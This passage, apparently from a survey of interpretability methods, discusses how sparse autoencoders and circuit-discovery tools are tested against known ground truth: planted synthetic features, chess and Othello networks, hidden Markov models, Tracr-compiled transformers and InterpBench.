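Yan and colleagues give an example in which a shared error could be dangerous. In a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, one neuron supposedly represents cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If most of the cloudy lungs in the sample came from that hospital, nearly every bootstrap run could produce the label "lung opacity". Retraining the network might not help, because a new network could learn the same shortcut. Finding the mistake would take X-rays that show one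 feature without the other, such as healthy lungs with the hospital's markings.

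## Synthetic activations with planted features

To test whether a dictionary is correct, researchers need activations whose features they already know, because random controls and repeated runs can't show this. The simplest way to get such activations is to choose a list of directions and add them together in random combinations, without using a network. Researchers then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the resulting vectors and compare its latents directly with the list, which is an external reference because they fixed it before training the SAE.

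### Generating activations from a known dictionary

Let $d_1, \dots, d_N$ be the planted directions, each a vector of length 1 in a space of $m$ dimensions. A synthetic activation is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, s_i\, d_i + h_0,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active in this sample and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is how strong it is, and $h_0$ is a constant offset. Researchers usually draw the directions at random and make $N$ much larger than $m$, so that the directions have to overlap. They give each feature a probability $p_i$ of being active, and draw new values of $a_i$ and $s_i$ for every sample. The SAE receives only $h$.

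In the simplest version, each feature is active independently of the others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds correlations and a hierarchy. To correlate features, it draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and activates a feature if its number exceeds a threshold chosen to give the right $p_i$. To make a hierarchy, it arranges features in trees and switches off any feature whose parent is inactive. It also allows at most one child of each parent to be active at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

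### Scoring recovery

Suppose the planted features are "animal", "zebra" and "grass", with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and strengths 3, 4 and 2. "Zebra" can be active only when "animal" is. Of ten samples, five contain an animal, two of those five contain a zebra, and four of the ten contain grass. A sample with a zebra and grass has the activation (3, 4, 2).

Now suppose an SAE learns three latents:

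- Latent A has direction (1, 0, 0) and is active on animals other than zebras.
- Latent B has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and is active on zebras.
- Latent C has direction (0, 0, 1) and is active on grass.

For the zebra in grass, B has a coefficient of 5 and C has 2, which gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The SAE reconstructs every sample exactly, so its explained variance is 1. It is also sparser than the planted features, with an average of 0.9 active latents per sample versus 1.1 active features. But B combines two features, and A is inactive on some animals. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the "zebra" latent has absorbed part of "animal".

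The most common measures of recovery detect different parts of the problem.

**Maximum cosine similarity** compares each planted direction with its closest latent. The values are 1 for "animal", 0.8 for "zebra" and 1 for "grass", which average 0.93. Some papers instead report the share of features above a threshold, which here is two out of three at 0.9 and all three at 0.75.

The **mean correlation coefficient** (MCC) is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of latents with features, so each latent counts for only one feature. Song and colleagues use it to compare two SAEs; here the planted directions replace the second SAE. If there are more features than latents, or the reverse, the unpaired ones are left out of the average. In the example, the MCC is also 0.93. The two measures differ when latents are duplicated. If A were a second copy of C, the closest latent to "animal"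 would be B, with a similarity of 0.6, and the average maximum would be 0.80. Because B can be paired only once, the MCC would be 0.60.

**The F1 score** measures when latents are active and treats each one as a detector for the planted feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activity that occurs when the feature is active, recall is the share of the feature's activity that the latent catches, and

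$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Latent A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/5, so its F1 is 0.75. B and C are active at exactly the right times, so each has an F1 of 1, and the average F1 of the three latents is 0.92.

MCC is below 1 because B has the wrong direction, even though it detects zebras perfectly. F1 is below 1 because A misses the zebras, even though its direction is exactly right.

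### High explained variance with few features recovered

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the average number of active features, so each SAE had enough latents and the right sparsity to recover every feature. They compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

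When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. Only three of the 3,200 planted features had a similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, although explained variance was about 0.67.

In the second experiment, some features were active in about one sample in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of features while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

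Feature frequencies explain much of this. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. An SAE could therefore miss more than half the features and lose only about 1% of the variance. Explained variance barely reflects whether an SAE has found rare features, which may be the ones a researcher cares about most.

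### SynthSAEBench

The standard version of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, and the rest have no parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model presumably has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents. They trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each.

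Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88. Their nested groups may prevent some absorption. In the zebra example, a small group that contained A but not B would reconstruct zebras better if A were active on them too.

Linear probes trained on the same activations had an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. A simple linear classifier could therefore detect these features, but the SAEs failed to isolate them. The probes had an advantage, since they had the correct labels and a threshold tuned for each feature. Changing L0 didn't close the gap between the probes and the SAEs, because a higher L0 increased recall but reduced precision.

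The fifth design, Matching Pursuit, chooses latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. It had the highest explained variance, but poor MCC and F1.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the planted directions overlap more. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for the other designs. They conclude that Matching Pursuit's more flexible search uses accidental overlaps between directions to build good reconstructions from the wrong latents. Choosing an SAE by explained variance would therefore have led to picking Matching Pursuit.

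### Why the two studies look so different

A recovery rate of 7 to 9% looks much worse than an F1 of 0.88, partly because the researchers used different denominators. Korznikov and colleagues divide by the number of planted features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents. An SAE with 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features, so even a perfect SAE of that size would have a recovery rate of only 25% by Korznikov and colleagues' method.

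The planted datasets also differ in difficulty, and a third one helps show how much this matters. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) planted only 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all recovered about 84 to 85% of the features, even with a strict similarity threshold of 0.95.

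| | Korznikov and colleagues (unequal frequencies) | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 | 1,000 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | 768 |
| Features active at once | 20 | 34 | about 10 |
| Interference | 0.45 | 0.21 | about 0.11 |
| Rarest feature active in | 0.0003% of samples | 0.05% | about 1% |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 | 16,000 |

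The row for interference estimates how much the other active features disturb an attempt to read one of them. Taking the inner product of $h$ with $d_i$ (and ignoring the offset) gives

$$\langle d_i, h \rangle = a_i s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j s_j \langle d_i, d_j \rangle.$$

The first term is the value being read, and the sum is noise. For random directions, each inner product has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so with $k$ other features active at equal strength, the noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/m}$ times that strength. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the noise is almost half as large as the signal. Even with the true directions, a simple threshold set at the typical strength would miss about half of the 20 active features and wrongly detect about 40 inactive ones. A trained encoder can do better by compensating for some of the overlap, but the problem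 is still much harder than in the other two datasets.

SAE design matters too. Even on Tang and colleagues' easier data, SAEs with the older sparsity penalty recovered none of the planted features at the 0.95 threshold. Their average maximum similarity was 0.205, whereas 16,000 random directions would reach about 0.15.

Some of the disagreement remains even on identical data. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka had the lowest average maximum similarity (0.31 with an L0 of 20) and TopK the highest (0.64). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best, but they did not test plain TopK, and they gave Matryoshka an extra training term to revive its inactive latents. Training details like this may matter as much as the design. Researchers also change the benchmark's settings. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient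 flow* (2026) uses 16,384 latents in one experiment, one for each planted feature, and turns off the rule that links a child's strength to its parent's, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

### Spurious minima

Tang and colleagues offer a theory of why an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features. To simplify the mathematics, they consider samples that contain one feature at a time. Using the encoder $U$ and decoder $D$ from the earlier definition of an SAE, without the constant terms, the reconstruction error is then approximately

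$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i\, \| d_i - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(U d_i) \|^2,$$

where $M_i$ is larger for features that are more common or stronger. The error is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each direction correctly, and nothing in the formula requires it to use a single latent to do so.

For example, take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents with directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the encoder uses the same vectors, the first feature activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). The second feature activates the first and third latents, whose contributions add up to (0, 1). Reconstruction is perfect, but no latent has a similarity above 0.71 with either feature.

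A sparsity penalty would favour the true dictionary here, because it needs only one latent per feature. In the zebra example, however, the penalty favours the wrong dictionary. The true dictionary describes a zebra with coefficients of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, while latent B uses a single coefficient of 5. Both reconstruct the zebra perfectly, so the training objective is lower for the wrong dictionary, and more training wouldn't help.

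Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and only two latents. The first latent is active at strength 1 on both features and has the direction (½, ½), while the second is never active and has a direction of zero. The SAE reconstructs both features as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ each. With the encoder fixed, (½, ½) is already the best direction for the first latent, and with the decoder fixed, 1 is already the best strength. The second latent receives no training signal because both its activation and its direction are zero. Training is therefore stuck, even though giving each feature its own latent would reduce the error to zero.

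This is a spurious partial minimum, meaning that it is a minimum only when the encoder and decoder change separately. Tang and colleagues prove that one exists for every division of the features among latents that an encoder can produce and that leaves some latent with several features. Consistent with this, resetting inactive latents during training lowered the final error of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

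Spurious minima have some reconstruction error, but it can be very small. If the merged features are rare, their weights $M_i$ are close to zero and merging them hardly affects explained variance. This matches what Korznikov and colleagues found with unequal frequencies.

The proofs are only a guide to realistic data, because the approximation requires each feature to be active in at most a fraction $1/N$ of samples, so that features seldom occur together. In Tang and colleagues' own dataset, features are active at about ten times this limit. They also tried fixing some latents to known directions during training, which should rule out some of the wrong solutions. For TopK, this raised recovery of the other features only from 84.9% to 87.6%.

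### Using planted features to test the metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests the SAEBench metrics on SynthSAEBench, where the quality of each SAE is known. Its author, David Chanin, helped create both benchmarks. Three of the metrics work on synthetic data.

In the synthetic version of sparse probing, the label is whether a planted feature is active, or a logical combination of two or three features. Chanin included combinations because a concept that people treat as one thing, such as the letter L, might be two features in a network, one for the capital and one for the lower case.

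Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE separates related concepts. In the original version, the experimenter trains a probe for each of four professions, then zeroes the $N$ latents whose removal most reduces the accuracy of one probe, say the nurse probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. The synthetic version replaces the professions with four planted features that share a parent.

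Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, the experimenter trains a probe for "doctor" on data in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman, so the probe may rely on gender. The experimenter then removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

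where $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time, the balanced one 90%, and the biased one 75% after the removal, the score is 0.5.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of L0, and built an "oracle" with the exact directions and activity of the 4,096 most common planted features, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the true quality of the 35 trained SAEs. Every task except those in the second row used only those 4,096 features, which Chanin assumes are roughly the ones the SAEs learned.

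| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (16 latents) | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features (16 latents) | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, although Chanin uses a lenient standard that counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure of quality. Sparse probing accuracy also saturates. On single features, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

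TPP at its usual setting of $N = 10$ was unrelated to the MCC and negatively related to F1. The mixed signs at $N = 500$ may partly reflect L0. Across these SAEs, as L0 increased, the MCC generally stayed flat or rose slightly and F1 fell, so a metric that merely increased with L0 would produce a similar pattern.

SCR looks acceptable at $N = 10$, but the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is a serious flaw, since the oracle is perfect by either measure. The oracle may have scored low because it has only one latent for the unwanted feature, so removing ten latents also removes nine other correct features. That would also help explain why better SAEs scored worse at $N = 500$.

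Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the benchmark, such as ones where features were active more or less often. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these correlations are imprecise. The oracle's rank is stronger evidence against SCR.

The audit could not test whether two other SAEBench metrics track feature recovery. The auto-interpretability score needs text that a language model can read and explain, but the planted features have no meaning in words. RAVEL, the causal editing test, needs a real language model whose answers can change.

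Chanin did run a simpler check on both, shuffling the decoder directions among the latents of a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. RAVEL's main score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but auto-interpretability stayed at 0.79 and sparse probing at 0.86. This fits the earlier results with frozen decoders, since neither auto-interpretability nor sparse probing uses the decoder directions. Sparse probing can correlate with the MCC on planted data only because SAEs that learn better directions also tend to have better encoders.

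### Noise and changes during training

A metric can track quality in principle and still be too noisy to use. Chanin ran each SAEBench metric five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If the standard deviation over the five runs is $s$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, the usual 95% threshold is 2.78 of these, so two SAEs have to differ by about

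$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference means much. For sparse probing with one latent, this is 0.035. For a newer version called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, it is only 0.004. TPP with $N = 10$ had an average score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so the required difference, 0.039, is larger than the score itself.

Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With $N$ at 50 or more, TPP got worse during training for all four. SCR got worse for two of them even at $N = 10$. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are faulty, since training should improve an SAE. For a real network, that improvement is an assumption, because a lower training loss doesn't guarantee better features. The results on planted features make it more plausible that the metrics are faulty.

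The last test compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each trained from three seeds. Researchers often need to make such comparisons, where any improvement is small. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the four versions. Four of these scores were basic statistics such as reconstruction error and explained variance, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. Reconstruction error ranked the SAEs in the same order for every seed, but the planted tests show that this kind of measure can be badly misleading, so the most repeatable scores are not necessarily the most valid.

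### Do planted features resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers construct every activation as a sum of fixed directions. Nobody knows whether activations in language models have this structure, and some concepts seem to need more than one dimension.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound. SAEs are designed for activations that are sparse sums of directions, so a design that fails on activations with exactly this structure is unlikely to work on a real network. If they are right, failure on planted data is evidence against an SAE, but success shows little about how it would do on a language model.

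I think the reply is mostly right, but it holds only if the planted data are no harder than real activations in other respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure crowding by how closely each direction aligns with its nearest neighbour. The average similarity in SynthSAEBench is about 0.15, and they estimate that a billion features would produce the same average in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Failure in such a crowded space may be weak evidence about language models, which have thousands of dimensions.

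Real networks also don't place their features at random. Shi and colleagues point out that the distribution of features and the training loss affect which features share dimensions. A network might, for example, keep two features apart if they often occur together, which would make them easier to recover than if their directions were random. They conclude that a planted test shows only that a method can recover features from data produced by that test's generator.

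The evidence is mixed on whether results from synthetic activations carry over to language models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction and that supervised probes outperform SAEs. But its creators knew about these patterns beforehand, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were by far the best design on their planted features, but on Gemma-2-2B they had no clear advantage over TopK SAEs with partly frozen random weights. The researchers regard the success on planted features as an artefact of the simplified data.

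A more encouraging example comes from Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know why some SAEs have many latents that are never active. Their hypothesis was that a large constant offset in the activations pushes some latents permanently below zero. If $\gamma$ is the size of the average activation relative to its variation between inputs, their theory predicts that the share of latents inactive for this reason at the start of training is

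$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 is the value for 100,000 samples. This is about 2% for $\gamma = 2$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$. The formula closely matched results on synthetic activations with a planted offset. Across 454 combinations of real model and layer, $\gamma$ then had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of such latents. Subtracting the average activation removed the problem. The result probably carried over because researchers can measure $\gamma$ in a real network, whereas they can't measure how many features it has or how much their directions overlap.

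Researchers also risk fitting their SAEs to the benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post by one of SynthSAEBench's creators, describes how Claude searched for better SAE designs on the benchmark. Claude found a dictionary-learning paper from 2010, turned its algorithm into an encoder, and combined it with the Matryoshka design, which improved performance by a few percentage points. According to the post, nobody has yet verified how well the improvements transfer to language models. They could be real advances or could depend on details of the generator, such as how often features are active. Testing the new design on variants of the benchmark would help distinguish these possibilities, but only a test on real networks could show that it is better for interpreting them.

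## Trained networks whose task state or algorithm is known

Synthetic activations have known features, but they don't come from a network. Researchers can also test tools on networks when they know the state of the task, such as the position of every piece in a chess game. Or they may know the algorithm, because they wrote it into the weights or trained the network to follow it. In both cases, the reference comes from outside the model. But researchers also have to show that the network uses the known state or algorithm, because a tool may be right not to find one that the network doesn't use.

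### Board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line between two of their own. Both networks received only lists of moves, not the board, and learned to predict the next move. A program can replay the moves to work out what is on every square.

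The reference concepts are yes-or-no properties of the board. In chess, 768 of these describe where pieces are, such as "there is a knight on f3", with one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Karvonen and colleagues also chose some strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage measures whether single latents match single properties. A latent counts as "on" when its activity is above a fraction $t$ of its maximum, which makes it a detector $\phi_{i,t}$ with an F1 score for each property $g$. For a set $G$ of properties,

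$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g),$$

so each property is scored by its best latent.

Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together predict the board. On 1,000 games, the experimenters record which properties each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any latent that detects it is on, and calculate the F1 score of the predicted board.

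The two scores can differ widely. Suppose five latents detect five different formations that include a knight on f3. None gives false positives, but each detects a separate 18% of the cases. The best single latent has an F1 of 0.31, while the five together detect 90% of the cases and have an F1 of 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents of this kind, such as one for a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3.

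These are the best scores for the contents of the squares:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the same paper's breakdown by property, the trained chess network scores somewhat lower, at 0.41 and 0.67, but still far above the random network. This is a much clearer separation than Heap and colleagues found with auto-interpretability scores on language models. The probes show that the activations contain nearly all the information about the board, so the information missing from the SAE features was lost by the SAEs, not the network.

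The scores depend on whether pieces still on their starting squares are counted. Karvonen and colleagues leave them out. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so one can guess much of the board just from a token's position in the list of moves. An SAE on the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01 without these pieces and 0.52 with them.

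Some of the strategic properties have the same problem, as the coverage scores for the best SAEs show:

| Property of the player to move | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant (a special pawn capture) | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Attacks two major pieces at once (a fork) | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 |

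Having a queen correlates with the move number, and even a random network's activations reflect the move number. The score for "can give check" may simply reflect how common the property is. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency $b$, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$. If the property held in 35% of positions, this useless latent would score 0.52. An average over all the strategic properties would hide these differences.

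A low score also means different things for different properties. Linear probes detect forks with an F1 of only 0.68, so the network may not represent them linearly, and an SAE that doesn't find them may not have missed anything. A property that the network does represent can also score low if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. In both games, earlier researchers found that linear probes failed when trained to classify pieces as black or white but succeeded when trained to classify them as belonging to the player to move or the opponent.

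### From the board to the rules

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the Othello network also represents the rules. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: a move to an occupied square, a move to an empty square that traps no opposing disc, and a move that only the opponent could legally make. They then replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones, so the legal and illegal versions differed in only one token.

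A linear probe on the activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a random illegal move gets a higher score than a random legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A second detector used no examples of illegal moves. It measured the distance between activation vectors at consecutive moves and flagged distances that were shorter than usual for that point in a legal game. Its AUROC was 0.68, and rose to 0.75 when Cao and colleagues measured the distances in the latents of one type of SAE. This detector did worst on moves to occupied squares, at about 0.60. The network had trained only on legal games, so the detector could be responding to unfamiliar input rather than to a broken rule.

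Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the rule itself. They collected 1,000 positions in which one legal move flips a particular disc and another does not. A probe's estimate of that disc's colour differed between the two moves by about 14 on the log-odds scale, which is the difference between probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%. The network therefore updates its record of the board much as the flipping rule requires.

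None of this proves that the network relies on its board representation. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests of the rules to future work, but they cite earlier experiments in which editing the board representation changed the network's next move. They also describe a network trained on championship games that treated the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it. Board properties would be a questionable reference for that network, even if a probe could read them accurately.

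Cao and colleagues' work also changes how one should read the older metrics. The standard code for Othello coverage divides by 192 properties but never scores the 64 for empty squares, so the highest possible coverage is 128/192, or 0.667. If the 2024 results came from the same code, the 0.52 for the trained network is 78% of the maximum. Cao and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs with similar L0 (an average of 184 to 260 active latents), and their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. L0 is therefore a poor indicator of how much of the board an SAE has found.

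### Hidden states that can only be guessed

A list of moves determines the board completely, but in many other tasks the input gives only uncertain evidence about the state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied this case by training small two-layer transformers on sequences from four-state hidden Markov models. At each step, a hidden Markov model produces one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then moves to its next state at random according to a fixed table $T$. The transformers learned to predict the next symbol from the earlier ones. The experimenter knows the hidden states and can calculate the best possible predictions.

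The experiment had three levels of difficulty, which differed only in how clearly the symbols indicated the state. In the easy version, the first state produced its most common symbol 78% of the time. In the hard version, it did so only 24% of the time, and the other states often produced the same symbol. At every level, the networks' predictions were close to the best possible.

K-means then divided the activations into four clusters, and the experimenter matched each cluster to a state using labelled sequences. On new sequences, he counted how often activations moved from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, which gave an estimated table $\hat{T}$. The score is the average difference between the rows of the two tables,

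$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} T_{ij}\,\log\frac{T_{ij}}{\hat{T}_{ij}},$$

which is 0 if they are identical. The clusters are self-derived, but the table they have to match is external, which is exactly the kind of check that clusters from an ordinary network lack.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
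| Shuffled cluster labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Training clearly helped only in the medium version. In the easy version, an untrained network did about as well as the trained one, presumably because its activations still reflect the latest symbols, which are almost enough to identify the state. With only shuffled labels and random states as controls, the easy version would have looked like the clearest success.

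The experimenter tested whether the networks used the clusters by replacing an activation with one from another sequence and measuring how much the prediction changed. If the clusters matter, an activation from a different cluster should change the prediction more than one from the same cluster. The difference between the two effects was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. He also set activations to the centre of a chosen cluster. In the easy and medium versions, this moved the prediction towards the symbols typical of the matching state, while using the centre of a wrong cluster didn't. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres had almost the same effect.

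In the hard version, even an ideal observer who knew all the probabilities could name the current state only 38% of the time, so the failure there doesn't mean that the network failed to learn the task. A good predictor has to track how likely each state is, and four discrete clusters describe four continuous probabilities poorly. K-means still returned four clusters, just as it returns two for a single bell curve. SAEs scored 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416, slightly worse than the raw activations at every level.

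### Compiling a program into a transformer

For these networks, the experimenters know the state but not how the network computes it. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by writing the algorithm first. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without training.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. Select-aggregate operations choose some positions and average their values, as an attention head does. One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation first sets `is_x` to 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages `is_x` over all positions up to and including the current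 one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations and how they depend on one another.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that every variable is ready before another block needs it.
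5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. These directions are at right angles to those of all other variables.
6. It combines everything into ordinary weight matrices.

In the example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. The weights contain no way of getting the answer without `is_x`, so we know without testing that the network uses it, and a tool that doesn't find it has failed.

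When an interpretability tool fails on a network compiled by Tracr, it may have failed only because such networks are so unusual. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and nothing is in superposition. They contain only the components that the program needs, and their attention heads select positions in an all-or-nothing way, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out. Success on these networks is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to read Tracr weights and write out the original program, which nobody can do for an ordinary language model. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs computed the right function.

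Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to overlap. Compression doesn't change the rest of the structure, and components that were entirely zero stay zero.

### InterpBench

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train new networks to follow the compiled programs. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, of which 85 are based on Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2.

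Their method builds on interchange intervention training. The experimenters first assign each variable in the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head. They run the network on a base input $b$, but replace that component's activation with the one it has on a source input $s$. They make the same replacement in the program and train the network to give the same output. If $P_V(b,s)$ is the program's output after replacing variable $V$, and $N_{\Pi(V)}(b,s)$ is the network's output after replacing the matching component, training minimises

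$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(P_V(b,s),\; N_{\Pi(V)}(b,s)\big).$$

This never tests the components that have no counterpart in the program. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and the network adds up three components:

$$(3x+2) + x + (-x).$$

Only the first component has a counterpart in the program. With a base input of 1, the network correctly outputs 5. If the experimenters give the first component its value for a source input of 5, the output is $17 + 1 - 1 = 17$, which is also correct. The network therefore passes, although the other two components perform calculations that aren't in the program. Replacing the second component alone reveals this, because the output becomes $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$ instead of 5.

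Strict interchange intervention training adds exactly this test. It also replaces the activation of each component $W$ outside the circuit, and penalises any change from the correct output $y_b$:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_W(b,s)\big).$$

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of test on every validation example. As a check, they measured how often replacing each component changed the output. After strict training, components in the circuit had large effects and the others had almost none. After ordinary interchange intervention training, many components outside the circuit still affected the output. The strictly trained networks also had weights distributed much like those of normally trained networks, which made them more realistic than Tracr's.

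In a less reassuring check, Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with values from another input, and some components outside the circuit affected the output. Strict training allows such a component to add the same constant on every input, and zeroing its activation removes that constant. The known circuits may therefore be slightly incomplete, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

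### Which methods find the known circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-discovery methods on the 16 main networks. They scored each method by AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a connection between components in the circuit above a connection outside it. The two best methods were ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, and a version of edge attribution patching (EAP). Their scores did not differ significantly in statistical tests. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients. Plain EAP did poorly, while the better version averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. Subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep, came a close third when applied to connections but did much worse when applied to whole components.

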